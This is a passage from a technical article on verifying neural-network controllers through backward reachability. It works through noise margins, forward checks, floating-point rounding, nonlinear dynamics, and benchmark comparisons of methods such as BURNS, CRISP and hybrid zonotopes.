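hᵢ becomes hᵢ − Hᵢ⁺ω_max − Hᵢ⁻ω_min.

The rest of the calculation stays the same. This step adds no conservatism, because the next state must satisfy every facet's constraint under every noise value, and we can check the facets one at a time. In the one-dimensional example, noise of up to 0.1 shrinks the target to [−0.4, 0.4] and the exact backprojection set from [−0.5, 1] to [−0.4, 0.8].

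Sensor noise requires two changes. The network may receive a reading outside the relaxation box, so we first widen its input box by the noise limits and run CROWN over the wider box. Everett and colleagues do the same in their forward analysis. The bounds then hold at the reading, but the reading is not the state. In the condition for facet i, the bounds contribute the row

Gᵢ = (HᵢB)⁺Ψ + (HᵢB)⁻Φ,

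which multiplies x + ν. The worst sensor error therefore adds Gᵢ⁺ν_max + Gᵢ⁻ν_min to the left side, and we have to subtract this amount from the right.

The next table shows the effect of noise of up to 0.1 in either direction. The states range over [−1.5, 1.5] and λ is 1:

| Noise | Exact set | Inner set |
|---|---|---|
| None | [−0.5, 1] | [−0.167, 1] |
| Process | [−0.4, 0.8] | [−0.033, 0.8] |
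| Sensor | [−0.5, 0.9] | [−0.1, 0.9] |
| Both | [−0.4, 0.7] | [0.033, 0.7] |

If we widen the box but forget the second change, the calculation for sensor noise returns [−0.133, 1]. This set includes the state 0.95, but if the sensor reads 0.85 there, the network outputs −0.425 and the next state is 0.525, which is outside the target.

The engineer also measures the system's state with a sensor before starting it. If the sensor's error is at most 0.1, the true state can be anywhere within 0.1 of the reading, and that whole range has to lie in the inner set. For the inner set [−0.1, 0.9], the reading must therefore be between 0 and 0.8.

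Over several steps, the target shrinks again at each step. The exact two-step set is [−0.3, 1.4] with process noise and [−0.5, 2] without it. Without noise, 0 is the safest state because the system stays there. With noise, the system can drift left from 0, and this network never corrects that drift because it outputs 0 for every negative state. Noise of −0.1 at each step takes the system from 0 to −0.6 in six steps, so the guarantee for 0 lasts only five. For the same reason, the system can leave the target after reaching it, so the sets for different steps can't be merged on the assumption that it stays there.

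A small target may leave no room for a noise margin. The target in the 2021 experiment has a velocity range of 0.5, so allowing for velocity noise of 0.25 in either direction reduces that range to a single value.

### Simulation and a second proof

Simulating the controller from random states in the inner set is an easy way to find mistakes. Mixing up the signs in the one-dimensional example gave the set [−1, 1]. A quarter of these states miss the target, so 20 random samples would expose the error more than 99% of the time. Rarer failures are harder to find. If 0.1% of the states in a set miss the target, 1,000 random samples will all reach it 37% of the time.

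When there is noise, it helps to simulate its extreme values. If the sensor error is random and uniform, leaving out the term above causes a miss in only about 2% of runs. Trying both extreme errors at each sampled state exposes the mistake at 9% of the states.

The simulation should also run the software that will control the machine, because the verifier's copy of the network may behave differently.

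A forward analysis also covers the states between the samples. It computes an outer approximation of all the states that the system can reach from the inner set. If this approximation lies inside the target, it gives a second proof that the controller brings the whole inner set to the target. Everett and colleagues verify goals this way in the forward part of their paper, and Akinwande and colleagues use such a check to certify candidate boxes that they find by sampling.

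Take the cart's triangle, with corners (1, 0), (−1, 2/3) and (−1, −2/3). The smallest box around it is [−1, 1] × [−2/3, 2/3]. CROWN's bounds over this box, with λ = 0, are

−0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − 5/6 ≤ π(x) ≤ 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 5/6.

We insert these bounds into the equations of motion and evaluate the results at the three corners. The next position is between −2 and 1.67, and the next velocity is between −1.33 and 1.33. Both ranges are well inside the target, so the check passes. Evaluating the bounds over the triangle matters because the surrounding box contains (1, 2/3), from which the cart misses the target. A check over the whole box would therefore have to fail.

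If the forward program reuses the bounds from the backward calculation, it evaluates the same inequalities again, which can reveal a swapped sign but not an error in the bounds. The check is more independent if it uses a different program, or at least recomputes the bounds over the smaller set.

For a horizon of several steps, the forward analysis should run all the way to the original target. In the earlier example, replacing the triangle with its surrounding box produced false two-step guarantees. A one-step check against the box would have missed this, because the cart does move from (5/9, 2/9) into the box and the second step then leaves it outside the target.

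A correct set can fail the forward check if the forward bounds are too loose. The exact set [−0.5, 1] in the one-dimensional example passes with CROWN's bounds and λ = 1. With interval bounds, which allow any control from −0.5 to 0, the next state could be anywhere from −1 to 1, so the check fails.

### Rounding errors

The proofs so far assume exact arithmetic, but computers round their results. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (Jia and Rinard, 2020) shows that rounding can invalidate a verifier's results in practice, and gives inputs that violate robustness claims for a trained network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) points out that rounding occurs in both the verifier's calculation and the network's execution.

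The verifier can round every lower bound down and every upper bound up, so that rounding makes the inner set slightly smaller instead of making it wrong. Subtracting a small margin from the right side of each inequality has the same effect if the margin exceeds the accumulated error.

Errors in the LPs that produce the relaxation box can make an outer set invalid by cutting off states that lead to the target, but any box gives a valid inner set. The coverage test also depends on its solver being correct when it reports that no uncovered state exists.

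Hojny, Besançon and colleagues (2025), in *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0*, explain that virtually all MILP solvers use floating-point arithmetic with error tolerances and cannot rule out that rounding has affected a result. SCIP 10 adds a mode that solves MILPs exactly if their coefficients are fractions, as stored floating-point numbers always are. It can also write out a proof for a separate program to check. Cheung, Gleixner and Steffy (2016) introduced such proofs for an earlier version of SCIP in *Verifying Integer Programming Results*, arguing that they are useful because exact solvers can have bugs too.

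If a solver runs out of time, its best solution so far may not be the optimum. Akinwande and colleagues therefore report the solver's proven bound on the optimum, which remains valid if the solver stops early but does not account for rounding errors.

Exact arithmetic in the verifier doesn't help with the second place, because the machine still runs a rounded network. Murray measured how large this effect is for image classifiers. A verifier with exact arithmetic had certified that no change to an image below a certain size would alter its class, and a search looked for rounded networks that broke the promise. The sizes at which it found failures depended on the number format:

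| Format | Size of the change |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

At the much larger sizes people normally certify, the search found no failures in the ordinary 32-bit networks. But rounding error grows when large numbers in a network cancel. Murray added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and removed its contribution in the output layer. This changes almost nothing in exact arithmetic, but the rounding error grew about a million-fold, and some certificates failed at the usual sizes.

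The order of operations also matters. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 when computed from left to right, but 1 when the subtraction is done first. Parallel hardware can change the order from one run to the next. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) prove that correct bounds on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, and they know of no verifier that is sound when the order can vary. They mention fixed-point arithmetic, where the rounding error has a known limit, as an alternative.

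One can treat a controller's rounding error as another disturbance. If the deployed network's control differs from the exact one by at most e, then in the worst case facet i moves inward by e times the sum of the absolute values in HᵢB. Proving a value for e takes a separate analysis, like the one Murray develops for classifiers. For a small 32-bit controller with moderate weights, e should be tiny compared with typical sensor noise, but it is worth checking if the network uses 16-bit numbers or has large internal values.

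### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee holds for the model, so it depends on A, B and c being right. If the motor in the one-dimensional example delivers only 80% of the control that the network outputs, the system moves from the state 1 to 0.6 and misses the target. The process noise can include model errors with a known limit. For states up to 1, the control is at most 0.5 in size, so a 20% shortfall changes the next state by at most 0.1. The set computed for process noise of that size, [−0.4, 0.8], covers this error but leaves no margin for any other disturbance.

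The inner set also doesn't restrict the path to the target. A state in the set may reach the target through an obstacle, so Akinwande and colleagues treat reaching the goal and avoiding obstacles as separate properties. The starting states have to lie inside the goal's inner set and, for every step of the horizon, outside the obstacle's outer sets, such as those of Rober and colleagues. Even then, the analysis considers only the states at the time steps. When the cart starts at (0, 0.5), it moves from position 0 to 0.75 in a single step, so the analysis would miss an obstacle at 0.4 unless the engineer enlarges the obstacle to account for the motion in between.

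If the starting set passes the coverage test only with a union of the sets for several steps, different states may reach the target at different steps. If another controller is to take over at a fixed time, the whole starting set has to lie in the set for that one step.

The cart can also leave the target after reaching it. For example, the state (0, 0.3) is in the cart's triangle, and after one step the cart is at (0.45, 0.6), inside the target. After two steps its velocity is 1.65, and it has left the target.

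## Nonlinear dynamics and methods that encode the network exactly

So far the next state has always been Ax + Bu + c, but many machines have nonlinear dynamics. A car's position, for example, changes by its speed times the cosine or sine of its heading, which no fixed matrix can reproduce. Such systems require bounds on the dynamics as well as the network. Even on a linear system, affine bounds can stay too loose after a lot of splitting, especially when several neurons vary together. It can then help to give a solver the network itself instead of bounds on it.

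### Bounding the dynamics

Suppose the one-dimensional example has an extra term, so that the next state is x + u + 0.1x². Over a box from p to q, the curve x² lies below its chord and above its tangent at the midpoint. Both lines have slope p + q and are (q − p)²/4 apart. Over [−1.5, 1.5], the extra term is therefore between 0 and 0.225. We use the upper bound for the right end of the target and the lower bound for the left end, as with the control.

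With λ = 1, the inner set is [−0.167, 0.55] and the exact set is [−0.528, 0.854]. The inner set therefore covers 52% of the exact set, down from 78% without the extra term. Cutting the box at 0 raises the coverage to 93%. The same cut gave the exact set in the linear example because it made the network's bounds exact, but here the bounds on x² stay somewhat loose in both halves.

Functions of several variables take more work to bound. The tool OVERT rewrites them as combinations of one-variable functions and bounds each of these above and below with connected line segments. More segments give tighter bounds but a larger problem for the solver. Akinwande and colleagues instead use polyhedral enclosures, which place upper and lower values at a set of points and join them over triangles (or their higher-dimensional equivalents). These enclosures can therefore bound a function of two variables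 directly.

### Giving a solver the network itself

A solver can represent a ReLU exactly with one variable δ that is either 0 or 1. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, its output t has to satisfy

t ≥ 0, t ≥ z, t ≤ uδ, t ≤ z − l(1 − δ).

These constraints force t = z and z ≥ 0 when δ = 1, and t = 0 and z ≤ 0 when δ = 0. With linear dynamics, or piecewise linear bounds on the dynamics, a MILP can encode the whole feedback loop.

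If δ can take fractional values, the constraints allow every point in the triangle between the ReLU and its chord. CROWN's two lines enclose that triangle, so the MILP starts from a slightly tighter relaxation than CROWN's and then removes the remaining looseness by branching on δ. The encoding needs l and u for every neuron, which CROWN can provide. Tighter ranges help the solver, and stable neurons need no δ.

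### Growing a region around a successful state

Sidrane and Tumova use this encoding in BURNS, which they presented at the Learning for Dynamics and Control Conference in June 2026, after a 2025 preprint. Its name is short for "backward underapproximate reachability". It handles nonlinear dynamics and builds the inner set as follows:

1. Bound the dynamics with OVERT and encode the ReLU network exactly.
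2. Sample states and simulate them until one, x_d, reaches the target after k steps.
3. Solve a MILP for the state closest to x_d that *might* miss the target after k steps.
4. Keep all states closer to x_d than that one.
5. Repeat from other samples and take the union.

If we measure distance by the largest difference in any coordinate, each region is a box with equal sides, centred on the sample. No state inside the box can miss the target, because the solver would then have returned a smaller distance. This still holds when we bound the dynamics, because the bounds include the true next state along with some others. The computed distance to the nearest miss may therefore be smaller than the true distance, but never larger. If the solver runs out of time, we have to size the box by the proven lower bound on the distance, not by the nearest miss found so far.

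In the original one-dimensional example, the nearest states to the sample 0.25 that miss the target are −0.5 and 1, both 0.75 away, so the single box [−0.5, 1] recovers the exact set. BURNS counts states that land on the target's edge as misses but includes the edge of the box. From the sample 0.7, the box is only [0.4, 1].

In the two-dimensional cart example, the area of the box depends heavily on the sample. From the origin, the nearest miss is 0.5 away, at (0.5, 0.5), where the next velocity reaches the limit of 1.5. The resulting box, [−0.5, 0.5] × [−0.5, 0.5], has an area of 1. From the sample (−1, 0), the nearest miss is 0.75 away, at (−1.75, −0.75), where the next position is −2.5. That box has an area of 2.25. The triangle from CROWN's bounds had an area of 1.33, though it could not extend beyond its relaxation box.

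With nonlinear dynamics, a successful sample may produce no box. In the example with the extra term, the network moves the state 0.7 to 0.399, which is inside the target. But the bounds over [−1.5, 1.5] allow a next state as high as 0.575, so the sample counts as a possible miss and the distance is zero.

Sidrane and Tumova tested BURNS on the planar robot mentioned earlier, which moves at constant speed with a heading set by a network with three layers of ten neurons. The goal was a 2 × 1 rectangle. They estimated the coverage from 10,000 random samples per step:

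| Boxes per step | Coverage, one step back | Coverage, seven steps back | Coverage, all steps together | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 34% | 34% | 59% | 3.1 min |
| 15 | 85% | 64% | 88% | 8.5 min |
| 25 | 96% | 80% | 94% | 13.2 min |

These are good results for a nonlinear system. With only five boxes, coverage varies from 15% to 67% between steps, depending on where the samples fall. With more boxes, coverage mostly declines as the horizon grows, probably because errors in the bounds on the dynamics accumulate.

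BURNS puts k copies of the loop into one MILP and checks only whether the last state is in the original target. Because it doesn't use the inner set for one step as the target for the next, it avoids the shrinking targets that emptied the inner set in the one-dimensional example. The MILP grows with each step, so for seven steps the solver has to handle 210 ReLUs, and the last step took more than half of the total time.

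### Proposing a box and then proving it

In March 2026, Akinwande and colleagues published, as part of the FABRIC strategy, methods that propose a box and accept it only if it passes the forward check described in the previous section. The proposal can come from any convenient source, including samples or guesswork, because the guarantee depends only on this check.

The search starts from an outer set from DRIPy, the nonlinear version of DRIP. Each round solves two MILPs per state coordinate to find the new box. Unlike computing the backreachable box, this requires no limits on the control, because the first region is the system's operating domain.

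Three methods propose boxes inside the outer set:

- **SHARP** shrinks the outer box toward its centre, with a separate factor for each coordinate, and runs the forward check on each attempt.
- **CRISP** simulates a dense sample of states from the outer set and finds the largest box inside the convex hull of those that succeed.
- **CLEAN** looks for the largest box that contains none of the samples that fail. This takes a MILP, because for every failing sample the solver has to choose a coordinate in which the box excludes it.

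If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the check, it becomes the new outer set and the method runs again, up to ten times. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*, a short paper from January, describes early versions of all three methods, including a simpler form of SHARP that shrinks every coordinate by the same factor.

SHARP is at a disadvantage when the outer set is lopsided. In the one-dimensional example, the affine outer set was [−0.5, 7/6], centred at 1/3. To exclude the failing states on the right, SHARP also has to exclude successful ones on the left, so the best it can return is [−1/3, 1]. CRISP would find successes almost all the way from −0.5 to 1 and propose nearly the whole exact set.

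When the exact set isn't convex, as with the cart, the convex hull of the successes can include failures, and CRISP may propose a box that contains some. The forward check has to reject such a box, so the mistake wastes time but can't produce a false guarantee.

Any sound forward algorithm can serve as the check. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four current tools for nonlinear systems and run them on 12 benchmarks. One, CROWN-Reach, combines CROWN's affine bounds on the network with Taylor models of the dynamics (polynomials with an error interval) and splits the starting set to tighten the result. Another, immrax, also uses CROWN but assumes that the network updates the control continuously, so its certificate would not directly apply to a machine that updates the control only every 0.2 seconds. All four tools model motion in continuous time,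 which is an advantage over the method of Akinwande and colleagues, who approximate it in discrete steps.

### How the methods compare on nonlinear systems

Akinwande and colleagues compared their three methods with BURNS on systems adapted from earlier rounds of the same competition. TORA is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm, and has four state variables. Unicycle is a simple car, also with four, and Attitude is a rotating aircraft with six. The analysis went back five steps from the goal. These are the results for the smallest controller of each system, with the volume of the inner set and the computing time:

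| System (hidden layers) | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (3 × 50) | 6.35 × 10⁻⁴, 33 s | 1.85 × 10⁻⁵, 6.6 s | 3.82 × 10⁻⁴, 8.5 s | 2.41 × 10⁻⁶, 6.8 s |
| Unicycle (1 × 250) | Zero volume, 606 s | 0.0059, 158 s | 0.0194, 137 s | 0.0167, 50 s |
| Attitude (3 × 32) | Zero volume, 558 s | 1.31 × 10⁻⁴, 5.0 h | 6.86 × 10⁻⁴, 1.5 h | 4.05 × 10⁻⁴, 3.8 h |

On TORA, BURNS found the largest set, about 1.7 times the volume of CRISP's, but took almost four times as long. The difference in volume is large partly because small differences in length compound over four dimensions. A four-dimensional cube with BURNS's volume has sides of 0.16, compared with 0.14 for CRISP's. The same conversion gives sides of about 0.3 for CRISP's set on Attitude, so that set is not as small as its volume suggests.

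On the two harder systems, only the new methods returned usable sets. CRISP was usually the best of them, but for the largest Unicycle controller, CLEAN's set was almost twice as large as CRISP's.

The test put BURNS at a disadvantage in some ways. Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented it from its paper and reported the best of ten attempts. That result was apparently a single box, whereas BURNS is designed to combine many. On Attitude, they also used coarser bounds on the dynamics for BURNS because it ran out of time with finer ones.

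The failure on Attitude comes mostly from sampling. BURNS drew up to 50 million states from the whole operating domain, which has a volume of about 590,000. At that density, a region the size of CRISP's box would receive 0.06 samples on average. This looks fixable, since BURNS could draw its samples from DRIPy's outer set too. On Unicycle, BURNS ran to completion, but its boxes had zero volume. The bounds on the dynamics may have been too loose around the samples, as at 0.7 in the example above, or the solver may have stopped before it could prove a positive distance.

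Network size had little effect. Making the Attitude controller's layers four times as wide raised CRISP's running time by only 2% and barely changed the volume. For Unicycle, going from 250 to 1,000 neurons raised the running time by 40%. The dynamics and the number of state variables seem to account for most of the running time, at least for networks of this size.

The outer sets improved much more than the inner ones. For the Attitude obstacle, HyBReach-MILP, the nonlinear method of Rober and colleagues, returned a set that fills 63% of the operating domain, which is too large to be much use to an engineer. DRIPy's set was almost 3,000 times smaller and took less time to compute. Part of this difference arises because HyBReach-MILP often reached its time limit, and the comparison then used the looser bounds it had proved so far.

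### When to combine forward and backward analysis

FABRIC itself combines these backward sets with forward analysis. The times given earlier were only for reaching the goal, so they leave out part of the cost. One forward run can check both the goal and the obstacle, but FABRIC needs a backward inner set for the goal and a backward outer set for the obstacle. For the largest controllers, the times are:

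| System | Forward alone, both checks | FABRIC, goal | FABRIC, obstacle | FABRIC, total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s | 25.6 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s | 793 s |
| Attitude | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s | 14,841 s |

On Unicycle, the combination is more than seven times faster for each check on its own and almost four times faster for both together. On Attitude, it helps with the obstacle but takes about twice as long overall, because each inner set needs repeated forward checks. Akinwande and colleagues chose the split between forward and backward steps by hand and leave automating that choice to future work.

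It therefore makes sense to try one forward run first when the starting set is known. If it is too slow or too loose, replacing the last few steps with backward analysis may help. The backward sets also remain valid when the starting set changes, so they could be useful to an engineer who wants to test many starting sets, though the experiments don't measure this.

### Exact sets with hybrid zonotopes

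For a linear system with a ReLU network, the exact formula in *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Systems Using Hybrid Zonotopes* describes the backprojection set as all points

c + G₁ξ + G₂β,

where each entry of ξ is between −1 and 1, each entry of β is either −1 or 1, and the two satisfy some linear equations. (The symbols differ from the paper's, and c here is the centre of the set.) Fixing β leaves a polytope, so a hybrid zonotope with b two-valued variables can represent a union of up to 2ᵇ polytopes without listing them.

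The graph of a ReLU over a bounded range consists of two line segments, one flat and one with a slope of 1. A hybrid zonotope can represent both with a single two-valued variable. Combining the neurons' graphs layer by layer gives the graph of the whole network, the set of all pairs (x, π(x)). We then keep the pairs for which Ax + Bπ(x) + c lies in the target and drop the control to get the exact set P. This requires no relaxation box or splitting. To go back another time step, we repeat the calculation with P as the target.

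Each neuron adds four continuous variables, one two-valued variable and three equations per time step, so the description grows linearly with the number of neurons and time steps. The paper's test on the double integrator used hidden layers of ten and five neurons, plus two neurons to clip the control. Five steps back, the set had 352 continuous variables, 85 two-valued ones and 265 equations. Computing all five sets took 0.045 seconds, compared with 1.23 seconds for BReach-LP and 11.7 for ReBReach-LP. The exact sets proved that the system avoids the obstacle, while both other methods gave a false alarm. Computation times were similar for a ground robot with four state variables.

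The sets are quick to compute because the formula only assembles matrices. Checking whether the starting set overlaps one of them is slower, because it requires solving a MILP. On the double integrator, these checks took 0.64 seconds, 14 times as long as computing the sets. Larger networks may be much harder to check. The medium TORA controller has 300 hidden neurons, so five steps would need about 1,500 binary variables, and the paper's tests use at most 95.

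The paper tests for obstacles, but its method can also prove that a system reaches a target. We treat everything outside the target as the obstacle and check that no starting state leads there. In the one-dimensional example with states in [−1.5, 1.5], the states that end outside the target, or on its edge, are [−1.5, −0.5] and [1, 1.5]. The starting set [−0.2, 0.9] overlaps neither interval, so every state in it reaches the target. The region of states must be large enough to contain every next state, or the test could miss some failures.

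With nonlinear dynamics the sets are no longer exact, because a hybrid zonotope has flat sides and can't follow a curve. *Hybrid Zonotope-Based Backward Reachability Analysis for Neural Feedback Systems* (Zhang, Zhang and Xu, 2024) encloses the dynamics in a union of polytopes and computes outer sets. It tests whether *some* next state in the enclosure lies in the target, which doesn't guarantee that the system will reach the target. Computing an outer set for the region outside the target and removing it from the states under consideration would leave an inner set, as in PREMAP's workaround for INVPROP.

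Their example is a Duffing oscillator, a two-variable system with a cubic term. Recomputing the enclosure over a smaller region made the sets much tighter, and almost all of the improvement came from the first round. Zhang and colleagues also handle tanh and sigmoid networks by enclosing each activation function, which again gives outer sets.

### Training a network to follow the sets

All the methods above take the network as given. Xu, Serry and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Neural Network Safe Tracking Controllers from Backward Reachable Sets*, compute the sets first and then train a network to follow them. They start with a planned path to the target and build a chain of sets around it. From any state in one set, *some* allowed control is guaranteed to bring the system into the next, despite disturbances and linearisation errors. They train the network to steer toward the centre of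 the next set. The network's architecture ensures that it respects the control limits and outputs the planned control whenever the system is exactly on the path.

This avoids a problem that verification alone can't solve, which is that a poor controller may have almost no backprojection set to find. But the sets guarantee only that a suitable control exists, not that the trained network will choose it. Xu and colleagues therefore test the network with conformal prediction, which uses sample runs to bound the probability of failure on new runs of the same kind. The final guarantee in their example, a simple car, is statistical. An engineer who needs certainty could train a controller this way and then compute an inner set for it with one of the other methods.

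### Choosing a method

The next table shows the systems on which each method has been tested for backward analysis. A method may work on larger ones.

| Method | Dynamics | Largest controller tested (hidden layers) | Most state variables | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN polytopes, Everett and colleagues | Linear | 2 × 5 | 2 | Inner set, a union of polytopes |
| Hybrid zonotopes | Linear | 10 and 5 | 4 | Exact set |
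| Hybrid zonotopes with enclosed dynamics | Nonlinear | 10 and 5 | 2 | Outer set |
| BURNS | Nonlinear | 3 × 200 | 4 | Inner set, a union of boxes |
| SHARP, CRISP, CLEAN | Nonlinear | 3 × 200 and 1 × 1,000 | 6 | Inner set, one box |

(The BURNS row counts only tests that returned a set with positive volume.)

For a linear system and a ReLU network with a few dozen neurons, the exact set is worth trying first. It takes a fraction of a second to compute, and little time is lost if the MILPs turn out to be slow. CROWN's polytopes become more attractive as the network grows, because the time needed to compute them doesn't depend on a solver that may have to search through combinations of neurons. They are also easier to use, since checking whether a state lies in a polytope takes a few multiplications, which even a small onboard computer can do before the controller takes over. The searches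 with PREMAP suggest the bounds can work for controllers with a few hundred neurons, but those tests left out the dynamics.

For a nonlinear system with two or three state variables, BURNS can cover most of the exact set if there is time to compute enough boxes. With four or more, CRISP is the safer choice, although it returns a single box and may miss most of the set. An engineer could run CRISP several times in different parts of the outer set and combine the accepted boxes, since each is valid on its own.

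None of these tests computes an inner set for a nonlinear system with more than six state variables, and the fastest method took an hour and a half with six. For a larger system, it is more practical to choose a small starting box from simulations and try to verify it with a forward tool.
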